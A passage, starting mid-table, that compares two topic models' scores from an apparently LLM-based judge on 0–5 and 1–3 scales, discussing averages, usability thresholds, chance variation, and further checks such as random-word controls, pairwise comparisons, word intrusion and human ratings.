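| Topics scoring 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 2, 8, 15, 20 | 0, 0, 4, 14, 22, 10 |
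| Average on 0–5 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| Topics scoring 1, 2, 3 | 5, 10, 35 | 0, 20, 30 |
| Average on 1–3 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The two models' averages are nearly equal on both scales, but A has more excellent topics and also five very poor ones, while B has none that bad. A has the larger share at the top of either scale and B has the larger share further down, so which model scores higher depends on how the steps are spaced. Someone who will read through the topics and discard the bad ones may prefer A, while someone who will feed all fifty into another program may prefer B.

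Suppose the researcher calls a topic usable if its normalised score is at least 0.5. On the 1–3 scale, 45 of A's topics and all 50 of B's are usable. On the 0–5 scale, 43 of A's and 46 of B's are. The judge's assessment of the six topics that are no longer usable may not have changed, because all six could have scored 2 on both scales, which normalises to 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. B is ahead on both scales, but its lead on the 0–5 scale is only three topics out of fifty, which could easily be chance. Many topic models also start from random values, so the researcher should fit each one several times before concluding that A tends to produce poor topics.

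A few made-up lists would show whether the judge uses the scale sensibly. Ten words drawn at random from the collection should score close to 0, and a list of months close to 5. If the random words get a 3, either A's five poor topics are even worse than random words, or the judge's low scores don't match the scale's labels.

Topics could also be compared in pairs. Pairing every topic from one model with every topic from the other gives 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 calls if each pair is shown in both orders, but a random sample of 250 pairs needs only 500 calls. Word intrusion would provide another check without a rating scale. People who know the collection should also rate a random sample of topics from both models, preferably with some of the documents, because a judge can't determine from the words alone whether a coherent list describes the texts it came from.
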